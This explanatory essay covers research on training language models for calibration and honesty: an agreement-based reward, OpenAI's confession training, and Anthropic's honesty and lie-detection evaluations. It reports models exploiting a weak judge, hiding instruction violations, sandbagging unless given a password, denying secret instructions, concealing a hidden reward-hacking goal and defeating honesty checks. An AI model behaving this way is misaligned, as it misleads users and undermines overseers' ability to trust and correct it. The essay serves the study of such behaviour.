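Two methods, Rewarding Doubt and RLCR, reward models for stating confidence that matches whether their answers are correct. According to *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, stated confidence is an unstable target. A Llama model fine-tuned with RLCR stated different confidence levels for the same answer when the wording varied, so it may have learned something about phrasing as well as its own uncertainty.

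The paper therefore proposes a reward that ignores stated confidence. The model answers each question eight times, and each attempt receives

r = Q + λ[Qa + (1 − Q)(1 − a)]

Here Q is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a is the share of the other attempts that agree with it, and λ sets the weight of the calibration part. More agreement raises the reward for a correct answer and lowers it for a wrong one.

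Suppose the model answers "Canberra" three times, "Sydney" three times, and "Melbourne" and "Perth" once each. With λ = 1, each "Canberra" gets a reward of 1 + 2/7 (about 1.29), each "Sydney" gets 1 − 2/7 (about 0.71), and "Melbourne" gets 1. If λ were above 1.4, "Melbourne" would get a higher reward than "Canberra". The researchers avoid this problem in part by starting with a low weight and raising it during training, as correct answers become more common.

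The comparison used each method's average calibration error across the four question sets. Confidence was measured by what the model stated for Rewarding Doubt and RLCR, and by how much repeated answers agreed for the other methods.

| Training | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 0.173 | 0.259 | 0.201 |
| Correctness reward only | 0.186 | 0.258 | 0.206 |
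| Rewarding Doubt | 0.197 | 0.122 | 0.133 |
| RLCR | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.184 |
| Correctness and agreement reward | 0.108 | 0.111 | 0.130 |

The new reward had the lowest error for all three models, although its lead over Rewarding Doubt was small for Qwen and negligible for Mistral. It also reduced accuracy on HotpotQA, where Llama got 27% of new questions right, compared with 31% when trained on correctness alone. The improvement appears only when someone asks the same question several times, so a user who asks once may receive "Melbourne" with no sign of doubt.

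### Correctness and sincerity

Hindsight ratings, answer keys and calibration rewards all compare what a model says with how things turn out, not with what the model represents. They therefore reward correctness, which is different from rewarding sincerity, since a sincere answer is one that matches the model's own representation of the fact.

A model whose activations represent Sydney as Australia's capital may learn to answer "Canberra" when a question looks like part of a quiz. Fine-tuning with an answer key rewards that answer, although the model may still direct someone who wants to visit the federal Parliament House to Sydney. The model gets no reward if it sincerely answers "Sydney".

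A correctness reward favours sincerity only when the model's representation is its best route to the right answer. Suppose that on some subject the representation is right 90% of the time and popular opinion 80% of the time. Reporting the representation earns more, so training favours it. If the representation is right only 60% of the time, repeating popular opinion earns more, even where the two conflict. (Training might also improve the representation, which would restore the incentive to report it.)

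The agreement reward can work against sincerity more directly. If a model firmly represented Sydney as Australia's capital and never answered "Canberra", it would receive more reward for spreading its answers over several wrong cities than for repeating "Sydney". Its answers would then show less confidence, which is appropriate since it is wrong, but they would no longer reflect what it represents.

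### Training a model to report on itself

To reward sincerity, developers need some evidence of what the model represents. One source is the model's own account of what it has done. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainty. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer.

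Rewarding a model's confession separately from its main answer changes its incentive to admit a fault. Suppose a model breaks an instruction and the judge of its main answer has a 10% chance of noticing. If the model lost its reward by admitting the fault, hiding it would let the model keep the reward 90% of the time. With separate rewards, the model loses nothing by admitting the fault but may lose reward by denying it, because the judge of the confession may notice. Even a poor judge can therefore make admission the better choice.

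In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences with these numbers, but some labels were wrong, and it admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. This figure appears to be a percentage of all responses, so the share of violations left unconfessed would be higher. For instance, if the model had broken instructions in 20% of its responses, it would have left 22% of those violations unconfessed.

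OpenAI also trained both the main answers and the confessions with a weak judge that the model could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes in its main answers, so their apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. The confessions became more accurate and eventually covered nearly all the model's violations. OpenAI suggests that giving a truthful account with evidence is usually easier than inventing a coherent story that the judge will accept. This is plausible for simple violations, but it is an assumption, and OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

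Confessions do not prevent false statements in the main answer. They also fail when the model does not recognise its mistake, which OpenAI says explains almost all the missed cases. Such a confession may be sincere, since a model that represents Sydney as Australia's capital would not recognise "Sydney" as a wrong answer.

Anthropic researchers studied whether training can make a model more sincere without teaching it the facts in question. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, whether or not the model intends to deceive. They used five settings, all with Claude models that Anthropic has since replaced:

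- **MASK:** Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers questions under instructions that pressure it to misstate a fact.
- **Harm pressure:** Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers multiple-choice questions from users who seem to intend harm.
- **Password lock:** the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to solve mathematics problems well only when the prompt contains a password.
- **Secret constraint:** they trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to follow encrypted instructions and deny knowing about them.
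- **Hidden goal:** a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had learned to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this.

The most successful training method used examples instead of a reward. The examples paired prompts that encouraged deception with honest replies. In one, a car-repair assistant told to play down dangerous faults admitted this when a user asked. None of the examples contained answers to the test questions. Training on them raised the average honesty rate to 52%, from 27% for the untreated models. Adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%.

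This is fairly direct evidence of sincerity, because the models could not have learned the missing facts from the examples. Further training is unlikely to have just made them forget how to lie, since training on code, ordinary instructions or web text worked clearly less well. But the starting rate of 27% does not show how honest these models usually were. The researchers kept only those harm-pressure questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered wrongly under pressure, so its honesty rate on them started at 0%. Some of the training examples also resembled MASK.

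The combined method reached about 80% or more on MASK, harm pressure and the secret constraint, but scored much lower on the hidden goal. It is also less certain that the models knew the truth in some settings. When the researchers continued the conversation after the password-locked model gave wrong solutions, it admitted the mistake 77% of the time. But it also called 40% of its correct solutions wrong, so these admissions are weak evidence of what it knew.

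Wang and colleagues also tried to detect lies. The simplest method, asking the model whether its own statements were true, gave a lie a higher suspicion score than an honest statement 82% of the time. Using the honesty-trained model as the judge raised this to 88%. Probes on the model's activations did worse than simple questions. Rewarding a model for passing an internal honesty check can also teach it to defeat the check.
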